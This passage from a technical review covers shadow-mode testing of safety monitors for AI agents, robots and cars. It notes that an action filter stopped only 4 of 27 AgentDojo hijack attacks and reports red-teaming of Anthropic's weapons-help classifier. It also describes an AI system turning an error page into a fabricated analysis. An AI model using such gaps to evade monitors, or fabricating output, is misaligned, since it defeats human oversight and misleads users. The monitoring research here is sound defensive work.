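It matters more that all 262 failures in the experiments were timeouts, which waste time but cause no damage, whereas most safety rules exist to prevent damage. Suppose each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and each correct alarm came early enough to prevent it. Adding the damage to both the saving and C raises the break-even rate from 1% to about 11%, so acting on the monitor's alarms becomes worthwhile at its rate of 7.25%. The negative result for these monitors therefore applies to harmless failures, and a team should use its own estimate of harm in the formula.

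### Recoveries against disruptions

Software agents can also lose more from interventions than they gain. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict whether an agent's run will fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen.

The researchers then ran three agents on the same tasks with and without the critic. When the predicted probability of failure passed 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning to the agent's instructions. They tested each response with both the critic's raw probabilities and corrected ones, which gave four variants. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed, with the range across the four variants.

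| Test | Agent | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
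| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No variant beat the unaided agent on the first two tests. On the household chores, where the agents nearly always failed, Qwen-3-8B gained up to 2.8 percentage points. The table also shows drops of up to 1.3 points on the chores, which are within the experiment's noise, though Vasudev and colleagues write that no intervention did harm there.

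On HotPotQA, all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one example, an agent knew at once which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic intervened, the agent began a search, the search set off another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax-M2.1's runs on this test that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

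The interventions themselves caused most of the drop in success rate. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the agent succeeded in 57% of runs when left alone, 51% when the critic intervened, and 49% when interventions came equally often but at random moments. Even a perfect critic that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have added just 4 to 8 points.

### A threshold for switching intervention on

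Vasudev and colleagues summarise the trade-off with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks on which the unaided agent fails. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that become successes with intervention, and the disruption rate d is the share of the agent's successes that become failures. (This d is unrelated to the detection rate in the robot formula.) The change in the success rate is then

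p × r − (1 − p) × d

Setting this to zero gives the failure rate above which intervention helps:

p* = d/(r + d)

In a pilot with 50 household chores, Qwen-3-8B failed on about 89% of tasks. Intervention recovered about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes, so it should help only if the agent's failure rate is above p* = 0.56 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 82%. The agent exceeded this threshold, and the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 4.5 points. If the agent had failed on only 43% of tasks, the formula would predict a loss of about 27 points at the same recovery and disruption rates.

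The paper recommends running such a pilot on 50 to 100 tasks before deployment, with and without the intervention, and deploying the intervention only if the failure rate exceeds p* by a safety margin. The pilot has to enforce the intervention on real or realistic tasks, because a shadow log gives p but not r or d.

A pilot of this size gives only rough estimates. With 50 tasks and a failure rate of 89%, a recovery rate of 12% amounts to about five recovered tasks. If the true recovery rate were 5%, p* would be 92%, and the advice would change from deploying the intervention to leaving it off. The rates may also differ for other kinds of task, and Vasudev and colleagues warn against using a pilot run on questions to decide whether to deploy the intervention for coding.

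Chance can also inflate both rates. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, always picking the better of two ordinary runs would have raised the success rate from 57% to 68%, so the agent often succeeds on one attempt and fails on another without any intervention. In the extreme case, an agent that succeeds at random on half its attempts would show r = d = 50% under an intervention that does nothing. The net change would still average zero, but a reader could mistake the two rates for the effects of a powerful intervention. Running each task several times in both settings would show how much of the change is due to chance.

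### Two runs with the same risk and different remedies

The threshold p* helps a team decide whether to use an intervention at all. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines which individual alarms to act on. Suppose two runs each have an 82% chance of failing. In one, a stronger model could take over and finish the task, while in the other the agent has made a mistake that nobody can repair. Both runs get the same failure score, but handing over to the stronger model makes sense only in the first.

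To measure how often this happens, the researchers rebuilt an agent's run up to a chosen point, then separately tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. They used the same kind of household chores as Vasudev and colleagues. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%.

Calibrating the score does not solve this. If a score is calibrated, about eight in ten runs scored at 80% fail. The usual correction changes the scores but keeps the cases in the same order, so any group of cases that a threshold selects after the correction could have been selected before it with a different threshold. In one test, a correction cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change the quality of the decisions.

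Training the monitor to predict the value of handing over instead of the chance of failure, with the same inputs and the same kind of model, reduced its regret from 0.51 to 0.09. Regret is the average shortfall from the best available option. A shadow log contains the outcomes needed to train a failure score but not the outcomes of handing over, so a team with only a shadow log can only train a monitor to predict the chance of failure, which is the weaker target.

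The advantage held in a live test on 300 new chores, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the stronger model.

| Method | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Act when the failure score is high | 48% | 37% |
| Act on predictions trained on the results of intervention | 35% | 45% |
| Hand over every task | 100% | 40% |

Zhang and colleagues did not separate the effect of better quitting from that of better handovers, so part of the gain may come from quitting hopeless runs sooner. They scored a success as 1, a failure as −1 and quitting as 0, with small deductions for time and handovers. The best method scored only 0.03 higher than quitting every task at the start. The benefit was also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was having the same model check its own answer.

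### Judging each step as it happens

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, used written reasoning to measure how much accuracy a monitor loses when it judges a run before the run ends. Three AI models wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions. Eight monitor models, including one that had written some of the solutions, looked for errors. Each monitor judged every solution once as a whole and once step by step, with the later steps hidden.

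The monitors did slightly worse when they judged solutions step by step than when they judged whole solutions. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed) fell from 0.637 to 0.614. They named the step with the first error in 19.6% of faulty solutions, down from 26.1%, and missed 42.2% of faulty solutions altogether, up from 38.3%.

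The gap in accuracy is small, and 0.614 is inside the 95% interval for the whole-solution figure (0.605 to 0.666). The two conditions also differ in more than timing, because a step-by-step monitor makes a separate decision at each step. A single alarm flags the whole solution, so the chance of wrongly flagging a sound solution grows with the number of steps. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently, it will flag 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% of sound ten-step solutions. Reporting false alarms per step in a shadow log can therefore make a rule look much less intrusive than it would be for someone trying to finish a task.

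The gap was much larger when the monitors reviewing whole solutions also had the correct final answer, which raised their balanced accuracy to 0.796. Test sets often include these answers, but a monitor that must decide before the run ends will not have one.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, also measured whether alarms on tool-using agents came in time. In each unsafe run, they marked the last step at which an intervention could still prevent the harm. The content filter Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7% of the unsafe runs, but only 24.4% by that step. Scoring it on finished records would therefore count many alarms that came too late to prevent the harm.

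Two monitors designed to judge complete runs, ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, missed few harms but flagged 65.3% and 58.7% of safe runs. The researchers trained their own monitor to continue, ask a question or stop depending on how close the harm is. Its larger version flagged about 25% of safe runs and failed to intervene in time in 21.7% of unsafe ones. These monitors differ in training and purpose, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of judging step by step.

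Gu and colleagues tested all of this on recorded runs, and an AI model marked the steps at which harm became unavoidable. They count an alarm as timely if the monitor raised it by the marked step, so their results don't show that timely alarms prevented the harm.

### A laboratory guard tested in replay and in operation

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested one system with and without enforcing its monitors' decisions. The system, also called LabGuard, translates written laboratory rules, such as a ban on mixing two chemicals, into monitors that can allow, change or block a robot's next movement.

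For the replay test, the researchers wrote 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. Monitors built from LabGuard's own translations caught 41 of the 70 unsafe scenarios, and about one in seven of their alarms was false. Monitors built from translations that people had checked caught 54. Neither set caught the other 16, because LabGuard had no type of monitor for the hazards involved, such as a reaction that gives off heat.

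In the live test, the guard ran inside the control loop of a simulated laboratory robot. It intervened in at most 0.5% of control steps, and the robot's average success rate did not fall on any of the 14 tasks. On a liquid-heating task, success rose from 33% to 47%, though results varied widely between repetitions.

The live test is much weaker evidence about safety because the guard itself logged the violations. It could not record a hazard it had no monitor for, and there was no comparable count for the robot without the guard. A low count could mean that the robot worked safely or that the guard missed most of the hazards.

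A smaller experiment on pouring liquids comes closer to a fair comparison. The researchers made the robot prone to unsafe pouring, then used the same checker to score recordings made with and without the guard. With the guard, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode, and the success rate rose from 10% to 40%. But the checker used LabGuard's own compiled rules, so it could not detect unsafe behavior that those rules miss.

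The paper's summary also reports that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%. Robots had a guard in both cases, built from a basic translation model's output for the first figure and from LabGuard's full translator for the second, so the difference shows the effect of better translation, not of adding a guard.

### Promoting a rule on its detection scores

These experiments show that a high detection score is not enough to justify promoting a monitor from shadow mode to enforcement. The same alarm can help or harm depending on the response it triggers, how often the system fails without help, and how bad a false alarm is compared with a failure. Intervention helped on household chores and in some tests with weakened robots, so the experiments do not show that it usually fails.

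A team with a shadow log can do part of this accounting before it enforces anything. If the intervention ends the run, the team can use the log and realistic estimates of the losses involved to calculate a break-even false-alarm rate and compare it with the measured rate. If the system continues after the intervention, as it does after a warning or a blocked action, the team needs a pilot trial or a simulator that can restore the system's state at the time of the alarm.

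These numbers won't apply to most real systems. In the main robot-arm tests, 11% to 14% of runs failed, whereas a car in ordinary traffic meets a serious danger far less often. If only 1% of the robot's runs had failed, with everything else unchanged, the break-even false-alarm rate would have dropped from 1% to less than 0.1%. Severe harm raises the break-even rate, so a rule that prevents deaths may be worth many needless interventions.

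Simulators and benchmarks also leave out much of the trouble a real intervention can cause. A simulated reset puts every object back in place, but a real one may need a technician. Nobody stands beside the simulated arm, and the benchmarks don't include the drivers or customers who would react to an intervention. Road data include real traffic and failure rates, but nobody can return a car to the moment before an alarm and try the other response.

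## Passive runs of driving functions on public roads

Carmakers run driving functions passively because their customers drive much further than any test fleet. König's (2021) German doctoral thesis, *Absicherung hochautomatisierten Fahrens durch passiven virtuellen Dauerlauftest*, written in cooperation with BMW, compares professional test drivers with customers for a function that would drive by itself on motorways. The target is 100 million test kilometres in one month, so that engineers can repeat the check when the software changes. A professional who drives at 100 km/h for ten hours a day, 25 days a month, covers 25,000 km, so the company would need 4,000 such drivers. An average German car covers about 5,300 km of motorway a year, so about 226,000 customers' cars would reach the monthly target on trips their drivers were making anyway.

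König estimates that the sensors and computers for passive testing would add €1,000 to €2,000 to the cost of each car, or roughly €230 million to €450 million in total. He considers this too much for one manufacturer but affordable for a group, whose members could share the sensor design and each test their own software.

Passive runs have to cover long distances because emergencies are rare. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) ran a simple emergency-braking rule on recordings of almost 36,000 km of motorway driving, and the rule never triggered.

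### What Tesla has said, and what others could confirm

Tesla's later public statements about shadow mode describe how much data the company has and how it uses that data. They do not include the safety statistics that, according to Chapman's 2016 report, Musk hoped would persuade regulators.

According to Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, Tesla promised automatic emergency braking as a standard feature of the Model S and Model X. But buyers of cars built after October 2016 had to wait until July 2017 for the software that made it fully functional.

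In September 2017, Tesla switched the feature off again in cars built since late July, which had slightly different hardware. A spokeswoman said the braking would run in shadow mode while the company validated the new hardware on real driving data, and that this was standard practice at Tesla. A month later, Electrek reported from its own sources that Tesla had begun to enable the feature.

These reports support Tesla's account that automatic braking was off and came back later. They do not show what the cars recorded in the meantime, how many false activations Tesla found, or what result it required before enabling the feature. Collision warnings stayed on, so they may have prompted some drivers to brake in the same scenes Tesla was using to test automatic braking. The owners went without the feature for weeks while Tesla's website still listed it as standard.

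In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International in February 2018, Tesla said that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing features in shadow mode and that it could draw on "billions of miles" of driving data. That total does not give the sample size for any one rule, since a braking rule that ran for a month on one hardware version was tested only on the miles those cars drove that month.

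California requires companies in its testing programme to report each disengagement, when automated driving ends and a person takes over. Tesla reported none for 2017 because it had not tested any cars in autonomous mode on the state's public roads. Shadow mode did not count as autonomous testing because a person was driving. The state's report therefore did not show how well the shadow software performed.

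*Tesla Upgrades Automatic Emergency Braking to React to Perpendicular Dangers*, an article on the enthusiast site Not Tesla App, quotes Tesla's release notes for a driver-assistance software update. The update extended emergency braking to vehicles that cross the car's path, for example by running a red light. Tesla replayed past collisions of this kind and estimated that the new braking would have mitigated 49% of them. The article adds that Tesla tested the change over millions of miles in shadow mode.

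The 49% figure is based on crashes that happened, so it gives an idea of the benefit but not of false alarms. Data on false alarms would come from the shadow miles, but the quoted notes give no result for those. "Mitigated" can also mean that the crash still happened, but at a lower speed.

### Practice elsewhere

Waymo, which operates driverless cars, has its own test fleet and relies heavily on replay. According to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022), Waymo automatically simulates millions of miles of recorded driving with each new release candidate. Programs search the results for relevant cases because there are too many results for engineers to inspect one by one.

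*Vehicle Software Shadow Mode Testing* (European Patent Office, 2024), a patent granted that April, describes a way to choose where a car runs candidate software in the background. The system takes the car's possible routes, looks up places where earlier situations were critical or difficult, and keeps those within the conditions the software is designed for. A patent is not evidence that anyone uses the method. Cars using it would meet more difficult scenes per kilometre, so a false-alarm rate measured on those routes would need correcting before it could be applied to ordinary driving.

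Research cars can separate the software from the controls more strictly. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a car with a measurement mode in which the sensors and computers run while every interface to the steering, brakes and accelerator is electronically separated. This lets the driving software run in "ghost mode". In a customer's Tesla, software presumably kept the emergency braking inactive, since the company could enable it later without changing the hardware.

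### A virtual car that drives beside the real one

A passive driving function would soon have put the car somewhere other than where the driver has taken it. In 2015, Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner proposed a method for handling this, called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO). The function under test controls a virtual car in a computer model of the road. The virtual car receives the real car's sensor data but has no connection to the real controls. Wang (2021) developed the method in a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*. Either a person or an older automated system can drive the real car.

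The sensors measure distances from the real car, so the computer must convert them for the virtual one. Suppose both cars are travelling at the same speed when the driver brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds and the function does not. After those two seconds, the virtual car is 6 m further along the road. If the sensors detect a parked truck 40 m ahead of the real car, the computer places it 34 m ahead of the virtual car.

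The conversion works for a parked truck but can fail for moving traffic. If the virtual car brakes and the real one does not, the driver behind has no reason to slow down, so that driver's recorded car will soon run into the virtual one. If the real car had braked, the driver might have stopped in time.

Wang handles the growing gap between the two cars with two settings. The lifetime is how long each virtual car runs, and the birth cycle is how often a new one starts. A short lifetime keeps the virtual car close to the recorded scene but may end the test before a late consequence appears. In the earlier braking example, the car behind hit the front car about 4.1 seconds after the braking began, so a virtual car with a three-second lifetime would have disappeared before the crash.

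In *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, Wang, Storms and Winner (2022) demonstrated a silent testing method on two simulated cases and one real one. Saving everything would take too much storage, so the method keeps recent data in a ring buffer, which overwrites its oldest data, and uses triggers to identify critical scenes. The triggers use a new index of how critical a situation is.

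*Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Storms and colleagues, 2024) reports further tests. SOTIF, or safety of the intended functionality, concerns hazards that arise even though no component has failed. The researchers fed a lane-marking detector images altered to mislead it, and the method identified cases where the detector made errors. They also staged road crossings by pedestrians at different levels of danger. Running several virtual cars from different starting states uncovered previously unknown unsafe scenes, especially ones prone to false detections of objects.

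Staged tests like these can show that the method finds faults, but measuring how often the faults occur in ordinary traffic requires a representative sample of driving.

### Passive HAD, which hands the scene to a simulator

In passive HAD (highly automated driving), simulated drivers react to the function, as in the 2017 proposal by Koenig and colleagues described earlier. In *Overview of HAD validation and passive HAD* (2018), Koenig, Witzlsperger and colleagues proposed matching an individual driver model to each surrounding vehicle. Koenig built and tested this version in his thesis, which uses the German spelling of his name, König.

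The process has five steps:

1. The function receives live sensor data and computes what it would do, while a person drives.
2. If the function and the person choose different lanes, the computer saves the scene.
3. The computer rebuilds the road and the nearby vehicles in a traffic simulator. It can use later measurements to fill in objects that the sensors could not yet detect at the start.
4. It assigns each nearby vehicle the driver model that best fits that vehicle's recorded behaviour.
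5. The function takes control of its own car in the simulator, and a program scores how dangerous the result is.

Only a difference in lane choice starts a simulation. König argues that, within the function's speed limits, differences in speed will not quickly change the options open to other drivers. That is reasonable for ordinary cruising, but needless emergency braking in the driver's own lane would not start a simulation. König notes that engineers could add a trigger for differences in braking or acceleration.

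König modelled drivers with an established car-following model and neural networks trained to predict lane changes. The real data came from nine motorway drives in a BMW 5 Series, with 1,100 km recorded in nine hours. A general network averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on lane changes it had not seen. Networks for five types of driver averaged between 0.926 and 0.985.

These scores measure how well the networks reproduce lane changes in recorded traffic. The simulator has to predict how other drivers would react to the function's own choices, which is harder, and no passive recording contains those reactions.

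König tested the scene reconstruction by rebuilding four scenes from the simulator, for which the correct answer was known. The starting positions were right to within 10 cm. Two of the rebuilt scenes later diverged from the originals because they left out a slower car more than 100 m ahead, beyond the range of usable sensor data, so the test car never had to slow down for it. König also rebuilt a real motorway scene successfully, but could judge the result only by eye because there was no exact record to compare it with.

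**Scoring the danger.** One of the measures is a modified time to collision, T, which takes acceleration into account:

½aT² + vT + d = 0

Here d is the gap between two cars, and v and a are the leading car's speed and acceleration minus the following car's. If the gap is 20 m and the following car is 5 m/s faster, the cars will collide in 4 seconds at constant speeds, or in 2.6 seconds if the leading car brakes at 2 m/s². Other measures cover how late the driver could still brake and how close the car comes to its physical limits or to uncomfortable acceleration. The program converts each measure to a score from 0 to 10 and marks the scene as critical if the highest score is above 1.

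The function and the driver chose different lanes 230 times in the 1,100 km. None of the 230 simulations became critical, and a visual check confirmed this. To test whether the method could detect a bad function, König then added a fault that made the function choose to change lanes in a random direction about every five seconds, unless this would cause an immediate collision. With the fault, 43 of the 230 simulations became critical and two ended in a collision. Typically, the car moved right, into slower traffic, and had to brake hard.

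The test shows that the method can detect a gross fault. The 43 cases do not give a detection rate, because nobody independently established how many of the 230 scenes the fault had made dangerous. The 1,100 km without a critical situation are also a small sample. By the 3/n calculation, they are consistent with a rate as high as one every 370 km or so, and König's target was 100 million kilometres.

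The sensors' mistakes also carry over into the simulator. If the radar registers a soda can as a large obstacle, the rebuilt scene may contain a large obstacle too, and braking for it will look correct. König says that passive HAD can reveal only some perception errors and that finding the rest would take a second, more reliable set of sensors.

### Comparing commands directly

*Validation of vehicles with automated features through the detection of behavioral differences* (2023) presents the Shadow System, which records the human driver's control commands and the automated system's commands separately. Within a defined safety range, the driver and the automated system can issue commands without affecting each other, and the driver can take control at any time. An engineer can then compare, for example, how far each would turn the wheel in the same bend.

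The paper's abstract proposes that differences between the driver's commands and the automated system's will reveal problems in the system, but it reports no distance driven, error rate or comparison with known faults. A difference alone doesn't show that the system is at fault, because the driver may be making the mistake, or both may be driving safely in different ways. VAAFO and passive HAD also estimate what the function's choice would have led to.

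### Deciding whether the braking was needed

For emergency braking, engineers often replay recorded drives through the system and have people judge each activation. The European Union has required emergency braking in newly registered cars since July 2024, so these judgements affect a very common product. Betschinske and Peters find three meanings of "required" in the literature:

- The driver would have wanted the car to brake.
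- The situation was dangerous by some objective measure.
- A collision would have happened without the braking.

The same event can count as correct under one definition and as a false alarm under another. If a car passed a cyclist with 20 cm to spare, the driver might have welcomed some braking and most measures of danger would have been high, but no collision occurred.

Betschinske and Peters replayed traffic filmed by drones to measure how much people disagree. Their simplified system brakes moderately when a predicted collision is less than 1.6 seconds away and fully when it is less than 0.6 seconds away. It would have braked 358 times. The researchers excluded 108 of these events because a vehicle's track ended before the predicted collision, often when the vehicle left the filmed area. The other 250 were very unevenly spread.

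| Place | Distance driven by cars | Moderate braking | Full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 35,961 km | 0 | 0 |
| Motorway exits | 20,776 km | 0 | 14 |
| Roundabouts | 1,101 km | 59 | 7 |
| Intersections | 602 km | 150 | 19 |
| University campus | 124 km | 1 | 0 |

At intersections, the system would have braked about once every 3.6 km. Combining the data from all five sites would give one activation per 234 km, which doesn't match the rate at any of them. Shadow results therefore need to be broken down by road type, particularly if a fleet drives mostly on motorways.

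After removing 46 events with possible data errors or inconsistent annotations, the researchers had 204 left. Three people with a background in automotive engineering judged each one on a five-point scale. When asked whether the activation was correct, all three gave the same answer in 73% of events. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.697. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values from 0.67 to 0.80 usually count as acceptable, and higher values as strong.

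Some of the disagreements were only between "somewhat" and "strongly". The labellers also saw only moving boxes from above, so better footage might improve agreement. But they were specialists who all watched the same replays, and a company with many reviewers could see more variation.

People also missed faults in the data. In 38 events, the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped, which the researchers treated as a recording error. The three labellers each flagged between 50% and 97% of these overlaps, and all three missed the same one.

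### A fixed rule for the same judgement

Betschinske and Peters also tested an automatic way to classify the activations. It replays the other road user's recorded movement alongside a simulated car that follows the real car's recorded path at constant acceleration, as if the driver had noticed nothing. An activation counts as correct if the two collide in the simulation but did not in the recording. Every other activation counts as a false alarm. They chose this strict rule so that its errors would tend to make the braking system look worse than it is.

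The rule classified 36 activations as correct and 168 as false. This high share of false alarms is weak evidence about production cars, because the researchers built their braking system to be simple rather than to perform well.

On the five-point scale, the labellers' answers differed from the rule's by about 0.31 points on average, and from each other's by about 0.40. They gave those answers before they knew the rule's verdict. The researchers then revealed it and asked whether the labellers agreed. All three agreed at least somewhat with 92% of the "false alarm" verdicts, but with only 42% of the "correct" verdicts, which covered the activations that might have prevented a crash.

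In most of these disputed cases, the driver was still accelerating or had just begun to brake lightly. A change in acceleration of much less than 1 m/s² would have avoided the collision. Under the rule, this counts as a crash that needed automatic braking, but a human labeller may see a driver about to lift off the accelerator. Betschinske and Peters recommend using the rule to support human labelling, but not yet to replace it.

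### When the driver did nothing

If the driver did not brake and no collision followed, that is only weak evidence for labelling an activation as false. Emergency braking exists mainly for drivers who have not noticed the danger, and they would not brake even if the danger were real.

A safe outcome is only limited evidence that the function's intervention would have been unnecessary. Someone else may have prevented the crash, as when a pedestrian jumps back or another driver swerves. The driver may also have avoided it by steering slightly or easing off the accelerator, which a simple check of the brake pedal misses.

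A driver who does not react may also avoid a collision by luck. Suppose a certain kind of close pass ends in a collision once in 50 times if nobody reacts. In the other 49 passes, the log will contain a "would brake" entry with no driver reaction and no collision. An engineer who treats these passes as harmless will record 49 false alarms and may reject a rule that would have prevented the one collision. Treating them as harmless also skips the question of whether preventing one collision justifies braking 50 times.

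A driver's decision not to brake is much better evidence when many drivers pass the same fixed object. If 3,000 cars go under a road sign without braking and none hits it, the sign is almost certainly not an obstacle. Tesla's plan to whitelist harmless radar objects relied on such repeated passes. A child running between parked cars appears in only one recording, so there are no other drivers' reactions to the same scene to compare.

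### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

Developers often score a driving function by how closely its planned path matches the path a human driver took. The calculation is quick and needs no model of other drivers. But in open loop, every prediction starts from the human's recorded path, so errors cannot build up from one prediction to the next.

Suppose two functions each plan a position 10 cm from the human driver's after one second. One errs alternately to the left and right, and the other always errs to the left. Both have an average absolute error of 10 cm, but if they drive for themselves without correcting the error, the first stays near the middle of the lane while the second drifts 10 cm further left every second. A 1.9 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so the second function starts to cross the line after eight seconds.

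Waymo uses open-loop and closed-loop simulation for different purposes, according to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering*. Open-loop simulation checks the software's reaction at a single moment, which makes the reaction easy to compare with a reference. Closed-loop simulation starts at a moment in the log and continues with simulated data, and Waymo uses it to judge the quality and safety of the driving.

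In König's experiment, the number of disagreements between the function and the driver was a poor guide to danger. The original function disagreed with the driver 230 times in open loop, about once every 5 km. When the simulator closed the loop, none of these disagreements led to a critical situation, whereas 43 of the same scenes became critical with the implanted fault. The closed-loop results depend on how realistic the simulated drivers were, however, and nobody repeated the 230 scenes on a road.

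Realistic simulated drivers are hard to build. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek and colleagues, 2024) describes a significant shortage of real data for setting up and checking such simulations, especially data on how people behave around automated cars. It proposes collecting recordings from several kinds of sources in public traffic, converting them to one format and using them to fit the traffic models automatically. Until automated cars are common in the recordings, such models will mostly reflect how people react to other people.

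### The case for shadow data as a search tool

Defenders of shadow mode can accept these limits and still value it for finding scenes that engineers would not have thought of. Finding them doesn't require an accurate crash rate or a realistic model of the driver in the car behind. If a car logs "would brake" under the same bridge every morning, engineers may need only one look at the video to identify a false alarm, and they can fix it before it makes any car brake there.

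*An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes shadow mode mainly as a way for production cars to select useful data, and credits Tesla with being the first company to propose this explicitly. In the cycle it describes, cars screen what they record and send part of it to a server, where developers label it, retrain the software and test the result in simulation. König also uses passive HAD (highly automated driving) to save critical scenes so that developers can improve the driving function.

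A system that saves only disagreements between the software and the driver will miss scenes in which both make the same mistake. If neither notices a cyclist and the cyclist gets out of the way, the log contains no "would brake" entry and no hard braking by the driver. The 2023 overview therefore combines shadow mode with other filters. One detects unusual movements of the car, such as sudden turning, and another learns what normal driving looks like and flags deviations from it. Such a filter might save the scene with the cyclist, but only if the sensors recorded something unusual about it.

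## Shadow periods in deployed AI systems and faults at the mode switch

Companies that run AI systems also test safety filters in shadow mode, and a few have published figures from live traffic. Their filters check messages or an agent's proposed actions, so they can evaluate thousands of cases a day.

### What operators report from live traffic

*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes Nous, a filter that checks the actions AI agents propose and blocks those that would harm the company running the agents, such as emailing confidential data to an outsider. Nous combines fixed rules with a language model that assesses each action in context. It ran in shadow mode beside an older rule-based filter for more than 11 days, evaluated 30,204 calls, and then became the main filter.

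The two filters agreed on 99.47% of calls. Nous would have blocked the other 161, all of which the older filter let through. Zhang and Jiang consider 157 of these calls harmful and four legitimate, so enforcing Nous would have added about one false alarm per 7,500 calls.

That estimate depends on a weak review. Zhang, who developed Nous, checked only a sample of the 157 calls and knew what Nous had decided when judging them.

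High agreement is also little evidence about missed attacks, since both filters can miss the same ones. On AgentDojo, a public set of tests in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent, Nous stopped only 4 of 27 attacks, while a general-purpose language model with a short prompt flagged 16. Zhang and Jiang observed no regressions after the promotion, but an attack that neither filter recognises would not have appeared as a regression.

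Anthropic also used a shadow run to measure how often a filter on its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model would refuse requests. The filter is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran it on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A classifier that uses the model's internal signals and needs very little compute checked every exchange, and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that needs more. The filter would have refused 0.05% of queries.

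Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with 0.38% for the original version of the filter, but the two figures measure different things. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 0.38% was the increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. The newer figure is a share of queries, and one conversation can contain many queries. A better comparison is the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the previous generation on production traffic, which means refusals fell by about a third. Two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but they cost more to run and attackers found serious weaknesses in them more often.

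The 0.05% is an upper limit on false alarms as a share of queries, because some of the refused queries may have been real attempts to get dangerous help. It does not measure misses, since nobody knows how many attacks the month's traffic contained. To look for misses, Anthropic had people attack the filter for an estimated 1,736 hours. They made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

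A shadow period can also change the rule before promotion. At Uber, Pal and colleagues first derive a list of allowed requests from an agent's code and product requirements. They then use shadow traffic to add legitimate kinds of request that the list left out, which would have caused false alarms under enforcement. People review the changes because a common request isn't necessarily legitimate.

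Pal and colleagues report that about 2.1% of Uber's production prompts exceed the guardrail's length limit, and the system rejects them before the model evaluates them. A shadow log should count requests without a verdict separately, because enforcement could affect them even though the rule never fired.

### An observer that looks for plausible errors

These accounts include little about what can go wrong with a shadow run itself. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) gives a much fuller record, including ten faults in the component under test. Wu is an independent researcher who operates a system of AI agents that produces daily digests and analyses.

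In an earlier study, Wu found that a person reading the output as an ordinary user discovered about 70% of the system's silent failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. The hardest to detect were those in which the system turned an internal error into fluent, believable text. In one case, it received an error page and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that didn't exist.

Wu built an observer to find such text automatically. It runs once a day, at 06:30, and first applies five fixed checks:

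- error codes or other technical messages inside text meant for users
- strong claims, such as "research shows", that rest on blogs or social media
- exact phrases from earlier fabrications
- claims that two things from different fields are essentially the same, without a label stating the strength of the evidence
- repeated filler, or headings with nothing beneath them

If a check fires, a language model examines the text and must quote its evidence word for word. The program discards any quotation that does not appear in the text. If none remain, it changes the model's verdict to "clean". On days when no check fires, the program does not call the language model.

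In shadow mode, the observer's findings appear in a separate part of the daily report. In enforcing mode, they lower the system's quality score and alert a person. The observer cannot block or correct a faulty text in either mode, so its enforcing mode is closer to a warning than to the refusals and braking described in earlier sections. A false alarm would waste someone's time and wrongly lower the score, but it would not stop the system's work.

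Before relying on the observer, Wu tested its fixed checks on past and invented examples. They caught all six faulty texts they had been designed to catch, missed all four faulty texts of new kinds, and flagged none of the four sound texts. With only four sound texts, that last result is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 53%. Many failures also leave no text for the observer to read, so it cannot detect them. Of 24 past incidents that Wu labelled, the observer could fully cover three and partly cover five.

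### The shadow period and the rules for ending it

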